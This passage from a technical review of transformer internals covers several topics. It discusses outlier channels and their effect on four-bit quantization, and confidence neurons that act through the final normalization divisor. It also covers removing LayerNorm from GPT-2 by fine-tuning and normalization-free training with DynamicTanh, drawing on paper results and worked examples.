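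The most informative version used a single multiplier for all channels of a token. A larger divisor also scales all channels by the same factor, so if outlier channels exist to rescale the others, this version should be able to replace them. It reduced the outliers about as much as the version with separate multipliers, but its loss stayed close to that of the ungated baseline. The lower loss with separate multipliers therefore seems to come from controlling channels separately, which a divisor can't do. This makes the drop in outliers much better evidence for the rescaling hypothesis than the improvement in loss.

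### Results at four-bit precision

Developers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation, a step called quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If one of them has to represent a very large activation, the others are too far apart to distinguish ordinary activations. Qiu and colleagues tested whether their methods reduce this problem in the larger models, which they trained on 500 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, code and languages. SmoothQuant is an existing method that shifts part of the outliers' scale from the activations to the weights.

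| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Gated, with PreAffine | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Gated, with GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

GatedNorm lost the least from quantization, but most of its lead at four bits was already present at 16 bits. More than a third of that 16-bit lead came from one mathematics test, where it scored 62.7 and the baseline scored 53.9.

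PreAffine lost the most, even though it had roughly halved the largest activation in the stream. Smaller values in the stream don't necessarily help, because the matrices multiply the normalized vector, and PreAffine still produces large values while computing it. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on the outlier channels' fixed positions, identifying these channels in advance and processing them separately. At four bits, this limited the average accuracy loss to 2.19 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.12 points in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

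### Good models without outlier channels

The full title of Qiu and colleagues' paper calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training", and Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, describes outliers as "essential mechanisms". But Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, had already trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without fixed outlier channels. They made three changes:

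- They replaced Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, with Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. They kept Adam only for the embeddings.
- They gave RMSNorm a single gain for all channels.
- They added learned matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding, which spread large values over many channels.

In a comparison on 100 billion tokens, the model with all three changes averaged 41.4 on ten tests, while a standard model averaged 41.5. Its perplexity was slightly better, at 11.2 against 11.4. Excess kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest values are and is zero for a normal distribution, fell from 1,819 to 0.04. The model still had attention sinks.

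This shows that good training doesn't require fixed outlier channels, even without added gates, but not that the model can do without the rescaling. A vector spread over all channels raises the divisor just as much as an outlier of the same length in one channel. In a stream with 2,048 channels, values of about 22 in every channel give the same length as a single value of 1,000. Kurtosis is high for the single value but not for the spread-out vector.

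*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024) also reduced outliers without slowing training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It combined optimizers that don't treat each weight separately with a transformer block that has no normalization layers. In a small model, storing weights and activations in eight bits raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 in a standard model.

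These results suggest that the optimizer and architecture help create outlier channels, but the training data may also matter. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) finds no outliers in transformers for proteins and audio, which have small vocabularies, and suggests that uneven word frequencies may be a cause. *TWEO* (2025) argues that architecture and training are the main cause, because vision transformers have extreme outliers even though their inputs have no equivalent of very frequent words.

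### Outlier channels that affect the output directly

Not every outlier channel has a small direct effect. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied channels that are large for most inputs in the last layer, just before the unembedding. Each of the eight models they studied had 4 to 38 such channels, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers.

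Zeroing the 36 outlier channels of Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 49.9 to 32.2 percent, but in Gemma 9B it hardly changed. Zeroing the same number of random channels had almost no effect in any model.

In most of the models, the outlier channels raise the logits of common tokens such as "the" and "in". In Pythia 12B, its 36 outlier channels contributed about as much to the logits of the tokens they favor as the other 5,084 channels combined. Macocco and colleagues found signs that large gains and biases in the final normalization make these channels larger. A channel with a large activation therefore mainly rescales the others only if it also has a small gain or small weights in the next matrix.

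### Whether the suppression depends on content

A more direct test is to change the outlier channel in a trained model and measure the effect on later blocks. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this in Wan2.1, a model that generates video by gradually removing noise. One of its channels is large for most tokens, and largest in the first frame and at the edges of later frames. Cheng and colleagues changed this channel after one block, for tokens in the first frame and at the top and bottom edges of later frames, and measured how much the next block wrote to the residual stream.

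When the channel was set to zero, the attention and MLP blocks wrote 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as normal for these tokens. When it was set to 2.5 times its largest value in any token, they wrote only 50 and 52 percent of the normal amount. The shared divisor roughly predicts this reduction. If the blocks' outputs are proportional to their normalized inputs, the first result implies that the channel's magnitude was originally about equal to the norm of all the other channels combined. Making the channel 2.5 times as large should then reduce the outputs to between 50 and 56 percent of normal.

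In this model, the strength of the suppression depends largely on a token's position. When Cheng and colleagues gave the middle rows the position codes of the edges, the peaks moved to the middle. The text prompt had little effect on the peaks. The model weakens its updates mainly in the first frame and at the edges, which carry less information than the rest of the video.

In language models, Qiu and colleagues measured training stability, loss, activation size and test scores. They did not measure whether a fixed outlier channel grows for particular subjects or kinds of text, and they leave open why training benefits from the rescaling. If the channel did respond to content, it could turn down a whole token more in one text than in another, but it could not turn down just one of the token's features.

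## How the final normalization sets the model's confidence

The clearest known case of a model changing a divisor in response to its text occurs in the last normalization layer, just before the unembedding. A few neurons in the last MLP block write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. These vectors barely change the logits directly, but they make the residual stream longer, so the final divisor rises and all the logits shrink together. The model becomes less certain, but the ranking of the possible next tokens stays the same. These are confidence neurons, which many papers call entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread.

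Confidence here is a property of the next-token probabilities. A model can also generate statements about how sure it is, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) discusses whether these simply reflect those probabilities.

### One divisor for all logits

Suppose three possible next tokens, A, B and C, have logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the final divisor doubles and nothing else changes, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of A drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The last two columns of the table show the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

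| Final divisor | Logits | Probabilities | Loss if A is correct | Loss if C is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| doubled | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| quadrupled | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.37 |

Doubling the divisor raises the loss by 0.27 when A, the model's top prediction, is correct and lowers it by 0.73 when C is correct. To double the divisor, a neuron must add a vector about 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. A vector half as long as the stream lowers the probability of A only from 0.67 to 0.63.

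A neuron could not easily get this result by changing the logits directly, because it always writes along the same direction and its activation determines only how far. To halve the logits this way, it would have to subtract half of each one, and those amounts differ for every prediction. Doubling the divisor halves the logits whatever they are. *INTRYGUE* (2026) compares the effect to raising the softmax temperature, a setting that divides all logits by a number the user chooses.

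### Finding the neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these neurons act in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Earlier researchers had noticed the neurons in GPT-2. Katz and Belinkov guessed that they add a constant bias to the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues suggested that they regulate entropy, but neither group explained how they would do so.

Stolfo and colleagues looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with two properties. The first is an unusually long output vector w. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so one that survives training probably does something useful. The second is that the neuron hardly favors any token over another. They measured this with

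LogitVar(w) = variance of cos(uₜ, w) over all tokens t in the vocabulary

where uₜ is the unembedding's vector for token t. The logit of t is the dot product of uₜ with the normalized stream. If the cosine is nearly the same for every token, the neuron shifts all logits by roughly the same amount, and softmax cancels any shift that all logits share. Judged by its direct effect on the logits, such a neuron looks useless. Stolfo and colleagues selected six of them for closer study.

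### Holding the divisor fixed

A neuron in the last layer can affect the output in two ways, by changing the logits directly or by changing the final divisor. To separate them, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss twice. The first time, they let the final LayerNorm compute a new divisor, which gives the total effect. The second time, they held the divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that runs through the divisor is then

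1 − direct effect / total effect

Suppose a neuron causes the doubled divisor in the table, writes only in directions the unembedding ignores, and has an average activation of zero. Replacing its activation with that average brings the logits back from (1, 0.5, 0) to (2, 1, 0), and the loss falls by 0.27 if A is correct. If the divisor is held fixed during the replacement, the logits stay at (1, 0.5, 0) and the loss doesn't change. The neuron's direct effect is therefore zero, and its whole effect on the loss comes through the divisor.

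Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six confidence neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which was sometimes only a small fraction of the total.

They then extended the analysis to other models. The divisor accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. It therefore seems to be the main route in some models and a secondary one in others, although the percentages are only approximate because both effects are averages of absolute changes and the two routes can partly cancel.

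Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the ablation in GPT-2 Medium in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Setting the three strongest confidence neurons to their average values reduced entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The ablation had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm. They list GPT-2 XL as an exception, where the ablation made the model more confident. But the lower entropy in GPT-2 Medium also means more confidence, so it isn't clear how GPT-2 XL differs.

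### Directions the unembedding barely reads

A long vector can have surprisingly little effect on the logits. The unembedding of GPT-2 Small maps 768 channels to 50,257 logits, so it has more than enough outputs to use every direction in the residual stream.

Stolfo and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the matrix, which finds a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. These factors, the singular values, drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The last dozen or so directions form an effective null space, in which even a long vector barely changes any logit. All six confidence neurons write almost exclusively to this null space.

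This suggests another way to identify confidence neurons, by the fraction of a neuron's output vector that lies in the null space:

ρ = length of the part of w in the null space / length of w

If the null space has 12 of the 768 directions, a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.13. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect through the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group of neurons in Llama 2 7B, where they counted the last 40 of 4,096 directions as the null space.

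They suspect that dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, helps a null space form. Dropout favors storing information redundantly, which could leave some directions of the unembedding unused. In two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the unembedding had lower singular values in the version with dropout, especially among the ten or so smallest. This comparison covers only the null space, so it doesn't show that dropout produces more confidence neurons.

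### What else these directions carry

A vector in the unembedding's null space can still affect attention and MLP blocks, which have their own weight matrices. Earlier layers can therefore use the null space to pass information to later ones without directly affecting the next-token prediction. After the last block, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so a vector in the null space can affect the output almost only through the normalization's divisor.

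*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies how models use such directions in earlier layers. It defines the dark subspace as the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values, which is 256 out of 5,120 in Llama 2 13B. Cancedda found that the main function of this subspace is to support attention sinks. In Llama 2 13B, the fourth layer's MLP writes the vector that gives the first token its massive activations, and this vector lies almost entirely in the dark subspace. The initial idea had been that models might store information about the whole text there, where it would not disturb the next prediction.

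Cancedda tested this by removing directions from the stream, starting with the darkest, and measuring the loss on 405 English texts. Removing the dark subspace soon after the fourth layer greatly increased the loss. Two further experiments traced the damage to the first token:

- Cancedda exchanged the dark parts of tokens at the same position in different texts. This left the first token unchanged, because it has the same vector in every text. The sharp increase in loss disappeared.
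- Removing the dark part of the first token alone brought the increase back.

The model could do without many other directions as long as the dark subspace stayed intact. Removing a quarter of all directions about a third of the way through the network raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The exchange experiment shows that the dark content of ordinary tokens matters little on average for predicting the next token, but this content may still carry information. The exchanged vectors probably had similar lengths, so swapping them would have barely changed any divisor. Cancedda also found later tokens that received unusually much attention and had large dark components, but their vectors did not resemble that of the first token. The purpose of these components remained unclear.

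*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) returns to this gap and looks in the dark subspace of later tokens for signs of how heavily a model relies on its context. All of Cancedda's results come from Llama 2 models without instruction tuning.

### When confidence neurons become active

Confidence neurons reduce the loss from confident mistakes, as in the table above. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by capping its activation at its average. This slightly reduced the loss where the model's prediction was correct, but raised it where the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest confidence neuron in Llama 2 7B had a similar effect.

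Repeated text activates these neurons strongly. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which makes the model very certain of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. Four of the six neurons changed their activation substantially during the second copy. Limiting neuron 2378 to its average from the first copy lowered entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been making the model less certain. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was at most 20 percent.

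Two of the other confidence neurons instead made the model more certain, since limiting them slightly raised entropy. A neuron can do this through the divisor if it writes in the opposite direction to something already in the null space, which shortens the residual stream vector.

To find out what activates neuron 2378, Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, which largely switches it off. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes the information about which token the head is copying, the activation was still about 8. The neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. This signal probably reaches it through other components, because the induction heads' direct contribution to its activation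 was small.

This is good evidence that the final divisor depends on the content of the text, at least in GPT-2 Small. *INTRYGUE* notes that the tests covered only exact repetition, so they don't show whether the same mechanism operates when a model has to weigh a retrieved document against what it learned in training.

### Other ways to regulate confidence

Models can also adjust confidence without the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to approach the overall token frequencies in text, so these neurons can change its confidence by moving its predictions toward or away from those frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than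 they occur.

Calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is correct, may also develop before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) track it through the layers of several open models to complement explanations based on the final layer.

Training a finished model to follow instructions often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether confidence neurons are responsible. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors, it selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. These neurons were largely the same before and after training, and their weights were very similar, so the paper concludes that they cannot explain the change. That conclusion goes too far, because a neuron with the same output weights can still be active at different times if earlier layers have changed. The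 method also selects ten neurons in any model, so it can't establish that a model has confidence neurons.

### Whether the neurons can change the answer

With RMSNorm, a neuron that acted only through the final divisor could never change which token has the highest logit. LayerNorm's bias adds a fixed amount to each logit that the divisor doesn't affect, so the neuron could change the order of two tokens with nearly equal logits.

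In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that removing these neurons sometimes changes the answer. They gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could complete it from the context, from what it learned in training, or with something else. They then set a few last-layer neurons to their average activations and always took the most probable token.

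In Phi-1.5, they did this with 12 neurons. Among the prompts that the model had first completed with something else, 2.5 percent switched to the answer from the context, compared with 0.3 percent with randomly chosen neurons. Among the prompts it had first answered from training, only 0.4 percent switched to the context, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. In one of these, the prompt stated that the official language of Kentucky was Japanese, and the model's answer changed from English to Japanese.

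The neurons therefore suppress copying from the context, but they rarely determine the answer. In Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, removing them changed the source of the answer more often than about 99 percent of random removals of neurons did. The figure was lower in Mistral 7B (about 91 percent) and Pythia 1.4B (about 92.5 percent).

Llama 3 8B uses RMSNorm, so a change in the divisor can't explain the switches in its top answer. The neurons must have changed the logits directly, through the part of their output outside the null space. Such a small change is probably enough to switch the answer only when two answers have nearly equal logits.

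The neurons in Llama 3 8B may also not be confidence neurons in the original sense. Tighidet and colleagues selected them for low LogitVar and high ρ but did not require long output vectors, because such neurons in this model had relatively short ones. A short vector raises the divisor only slightly unless the neuron's activation is very large. Tighidet and colleagues measured changes in the answer but did not measure how much of the effect came from the change in the divisor, so the best evidence for the mechanism still comes from the older models that Stolfo and colleagues tested.

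Even a change in certainty alone can affect the text a model produces if the next token is drawn at random from the probabilities. In the first example, doubling the divisor raises the chance of drawing C from 9 to 19 percent. But because the divisor is a single number that flattens or sharpens the whole distribution, it can't make C more likely than B or raise C in particular.

Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last layer. In earlier layers, a change in the divisor can also affect attention and later neurons, so a neuron there could affect more than certainty through the same mechanism.

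## What changes when normalization is taken out

To test whether normalization does more than steady training, researchers replaced the divisor in every normalization layer of trained GPT-2 models with a constant, then fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further. The altered models predict text almost as well as before, but they are overconfident, the first token no longer has an unusually long vector, and confidence neurons no longer work. Other researchers have trained transformers without normalization from the start, with conflicting results.

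### Replacing each divisor with a constant

Heimersheim worked out the procedure on GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. It replaces each LayerNorm with

yᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ̄ + bᵢ

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation over a sample of tokens. Unlike σ, it doesn't depend on the token, so the whole layer becomes linear and a researcher can fold it into the next matrix.

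Replacing the divisors in all 25 normalization layers of GPT-2 Small with constants at once broke the model, and fine-tuning did not repair it. Its loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, while guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Heimersheim therefore replaced the divisors gradually and trained the model for some steps after each change so that the weights could adapt.

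The LayerNorm before an attention block supplies the input for the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim replaced the divisor for queries and keys first and the one for values later, because the values were more sensitive. This is probably because errors in queries and keys only change a head's attention weights, while an error in the length of a value vector directly changes the head's output.

The first token also needed special treatment because its massive activations make its vector much longer than the others, with a length of about 3,600 in GPT-2 Medium. Suppose an ordinary token's vector has a length of 500. LayerNorm brings both vectors to a length of 32, but scaling both by the constant that brings the ordinary vector to 32 leaves the first token's at about 230. Heimersheim gave the first position its own constant, did the same for end-of-text markers in some layers, and removed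 these exceptions near the end of fine-tuning.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. In the two larger models, the original procedure made the gradients explode, so they changed it in two ways:

- They updated σ̄ continuously during fine-tuning, since constants computed in advance had caused large, destabilizing updates.
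- They added a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the first token's standard deviation and that of the other tokens, measured at the final LayerNorm.

In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, they replaced one MLP divisor every two steps from step 20 to step 66. They then did the same for queries and keys, and replaced the value divisors one every three steps. They replaced the final LayerNorm's divisor last, at step 188, and continued fine-tuning to step 500. Each step used about half a million tokens, so the whole run used roughly 260 million. Across the four sizes, the runs needed between 0.3 and 1 percent as much data as the original training. The process remained unreliable, and some runs failed completely, most often while the value divisors were being replaced.

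### How much worse the models predict text

Fine-tuning alone can improve a model's predictions, so a fair comparison needs a control that keeps its LayerNorms and gets the same fine-tuning. On OpenWebText, the web text used for fine-tuning, Heimersheim's best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000, which was lower than the original GPT-2 Small's 3.095 but higher than the control's 2.966.

The table compares the models from Baroni and colleagues with their fine-tuned controls. The second set of losses is for a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied collection of text. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) lists both sets.

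| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, control | Without LayerNorm | Gap | Filtered Pile, control | Without LayerNorm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

A gap of 0.025 means perplexity is about 2.5 percent higher, and a gap of 0.067 means it is about 7 percent higher. In a blog post on the work, Baroni and colleagues list larger differences beside the filtered Pile losses, such as 0.081 for GPT-2 Large, but these don't match the losses themselves.

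Some of the gap may close with more fine-tuning. Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 Small for 1,200 steps instead of 300, and the gap on OpenWebText was 0.034 rather than 0.067. On the Pile, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that a model trained with the same compute would do that much worse if it had 93 million parameters instead of 117 million. A gap of this size matters for a commercial model, but not for one meant for interpretability research, where removing LayerNorm makes some attribution methods exact.

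Heimersheim also tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a passage. The model without LayerNorm scored 29.5 percent and its control 30.0 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so GPT-2 Small is too weak on this test for the comparison to be very informative.

### Extreme errors on unusual text

The filtered Pile excludes every sequence with a token that never occurs in OpenWebText, such as a tab or certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.47 for its control. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. The model's typical loss was close to the original's, but its loss on single tokens in those three sequences reached 5 million.

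A loss of 5 million means the correct token's logit was about 5 million below the highest one. LayerNorm makes this practically impossible because it gives the final vector a standard length, which limits how far apart the logits can be. With a constant divisor, an unusually long vector is still unusually long when it enters the next block, and the block may output an even longer one. In one of the three sequences, a piece of computer code, the loss jumped to about 600,000 and stayed above 6,000 for every later token that the paper lists. Attention probably spread the error to those tokens.

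Removing LayerNorm doesn't have to cause such failures. Kanavalau and colleagues fade out all the layers together instead of replacing them one by one. For RMSNorm, each layer computes

output = q · RMSNorm(x) + (1 − q) · c · (g′ ⊙ x)

where c is a constant, g′ is a second set of gains, and the setting q falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. They also penalize the model if the length of its last vector moves away from a fixed target. With the LayerNorm version of this method, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. That is still 0.18 worse than the control, while the gap on OpenWebText was only 0.05, so this model also coped less well with text unlike its fine-tuning data. With only three catastrophic sequences to compare, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the method.

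### What changed inside the models

In the GPT-2 Medium model without LayerNorm, the first token's vector had a length of about 300 to 500 in every layer, much like those of other tokens. The added loss pushes the vectors toward similar lengths, but Baroni and colleagues also saw similar lengths in runs without it. This agrees with the earlier account of massive activations. A huge value helps make a token's vector nearly constant only if a later step divides by the vector's length. Without that division, the huge value makes the token's input to every block several times too strong.

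Most attention sinks survived the removal of normalization. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 percent in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45.3 percent. The models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with query-key normalization also kept their sinks without large spikes. GPT-2 adds to that evidence because it originally had both, and most of its sinks remained after the spikes were gone.

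The model also became more certain of its predictions. The average entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 2.86 to 2.53, although its predictions had not improved. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034. The first version of the paper gives 0.0019 for the original model, but this is probably a misprint for 0.019, since the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the error nearly doubled. Both comparisons are with the original GPT-2 Medium, not the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning itself may have contributed to the changes.

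Removing LayerNorm should stop confidence neurons from working, because they need a final divisor that responds to the length of the residual stream. The same three neurons had the characteristic weights of confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Disabling them changed the loss of the control, though less than that of the original, and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

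But losing these three neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. In the original GPT-2 Medium, disabling them lowered entropy by a little over 3 percent, while removing LayerNorm lowered it by more than 11 percent. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and MLP blocks may also become worse at representing uncertainty when their input vectors vary in length. In GPT-2 XL, the three strongest neurons had about a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 Small and made the model more confident rather than less, so losing them explains even less of the overconfidence there.

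### Logits without a fixed scale

Kanavalau and colleagues point to another possible cause of the overconfidence. A final normalization layer keeps the length of the last vector from affecting the logits. Without that layer, training can make the vector longer, which scales up all the logits and lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit.

If the vector grows by a small fraction ε, the loss changes by about

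ε · (average logit − logit of the correct token)

where the average weights each logit by the probability the model gives that token. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A, B and C, the weighted average is about 1.58. Making the vector 10 percent longer lowers the loss by about 0.04 if A is correct and raises it by about 0.16 if C is correct.

Kanavalau and colleagues observed this growth in small models trained on simple children's stories. When they removed the final normalization without otherwise controlling the length, the logits quickly became large. Penalizing departures from a target length largely prevented the growth. The extra loss that Baroni and colleagues used doesn't prevent it, because that loss only makes the tokens' standard deviations similar and allows them all to grow together.

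This doesn't fully explain why a model would become overconfident, though. If the model's probabilities in the example are accurate, A is correct 67 percent of the time, B 24 percent and C 9 percent. Weighted by these frequencies, the changes in loss cancel out, so training has no net tendency to make the vector longer. Training favors larger logits overall only if the model is right more often than its probabilities imply, for example because it has memorized some of its training text. That seems unlikely to account for much of the overconfidence in GPT-2 models fine-tuned on so little data. When Baroni and colleagues presented their work at ICLR in April 2026, they still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

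### Training with DynamicTanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace normalization from the start of training with a function called DynamicTanh:

yᵢ = gᵢ · tanh(a · xᵢ) + bᵢ

Here a is a learned number, and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because plots of LayerNorm's inputs against its outputs in trained transformers often have a similar shape. When one channel varies and the others stay fixed, normalization transforms that channel as described by t/√(t² + c²), which is also S-shaped.

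DynamicTanh limits large values, as normalization does, but each channel's output depends only on that channel's input, so an outlier can't shrink the other channels' outputs. When the fourth channel of (1, 1, 1, 0) rises to 10, RMSNorm reduces the first three outputs from 1.15 to 0.20. With its input scale a set to 0.5 and no gains or bias, DynamicTanh leaves them at 0.46 and raises the fourth from 0 to almost 1.

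Zhu and colleagues report that transformers with DynamicTanh match or outperform normalized ones. *Stronger Normalization Free Transformers* (2026) searched for better functions of the same type and chose Derf, which is based on the error function, another S-shaped curve. It reports that Derf consistently outperformed both LayerNorm and DynamicTanh on images, language, speech and DNA sequences.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also had good results with DynamicTanh in language models with 7 billion parameters, where perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the pre-norm baseline. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the sink ratio rose from 46.0 to 61.0 percent, the highest of the normalization variants they tested. The model still used the first token as a sink but must have done so without turning a spike into a constant vector.

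Qiu, Huang and colleagues got much worse results with DynamicTanh in 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. They tried four learning rates for each DynamicTanh model and reported the best result. Their table also includes one of the failed runs.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DynamicTanh | 0.001 | – | training failed |
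| DynamicTanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated DynamicTanh, gated attention | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

Without gates, the DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate, and its loss was 0.252 higher than the RMSNorm model's. The paper reports 0.259, but that is the difference from its RMSNorm model with gated attention. Adding gates to both the attention and DynamicTanh brought the loss to within 0.005 of the RMSNorm model without gates, though the RMSNorm model with matching gates still had a loss 0.018 lower.

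Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model needs some way to rescale its activations, whether through outliers and normalization or through gates. The improvement from adding gates supports this, but gates also let the model train at a learning rate four times as high, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Why the DynamicTanh results conflict

A difference in learning rate most likely explains the conflict. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their baseline at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, then changed only the normalization. Qiu and colleagues trained their RMSNorm model at 0.0043, about 14 times as high. DynamicTanh worked for both groups at low learning rates, but only Qiu and colleagues compared it with a normalized model trained at a much higher rate.

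A low learning rate can itself raise the loss. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the learning rate of their pre-norm model to a quarter, its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, a loss increase of about 0.16. The models and training settings are too different for an exact comparison, but part of the 0.252 gap could be due to the learning rate rather than to what DynamicTanh can compute. Qiu and colleagues could settle this by training their RMSNorm model at a learning rate of 0.0005, a result their table doesn't include.

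DynamicTanh would still be at a disadvantage if it worked only at low learning rates. This limit might arise because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. When a · xᵢ reaches 3, the slope is about 1 percent of its value at zero, so very little of the gradient gets through. RMSNorm adjusts immediately when the residual stream grows, while DynamicTanh has to learn a smaller a.

The amount of training may also matter, since a disadvantage might appear only later in training, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues may have used far fewer tokens than the 100 billion they report. The researchers' experience with DynamicTanh also differs. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun co-wrote both the original DynamicTanh paper and the study with the 7-billion-parameter models, so that team probably knew how to tune it.

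Kanavalau and colleagues kept normalization unchanged for the first 5 percent of training steps, then faded it out over the rest. In models with 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all normalization layers except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent, excluding one run with an unusually high loss. Folding the remaining constants into the weights made text generation up to 18 percent faster.

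These results suggest that a good language model doesn't need normalization, but that normalization makes training more tolerant of high learning rates and less dependent on careful tuning. The evidence comes only from models that are fairly small by current standards.

### Successful removal and the original model

Baroni and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims about LayerNorm. They first concluded that it plays no large role in language modeling. In a September 2025 workshop version, they said instead that a model can perform about as well when LayerNorm is removed after training. In the version accepted at ICLR, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they limit this claim to the GPT-2 models they tested.

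The experiments support only the narrower claim. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so the model that works without LayerNorm is no longer the original. The original failed completely when Heimersheim replaced all its divisors at once. BERT likewise worked without its outlier channels only when fine-tuning let it adapt.

The failure doesn't show that the original model used its divisors to compute anything that depends on the text, because the model might have needed them only to keep the first token's long vector under control. The confidence neurons are better evidence that it did, since they affected GPT-2's output through the final divisor and stopped doing so once that divisor was constant.

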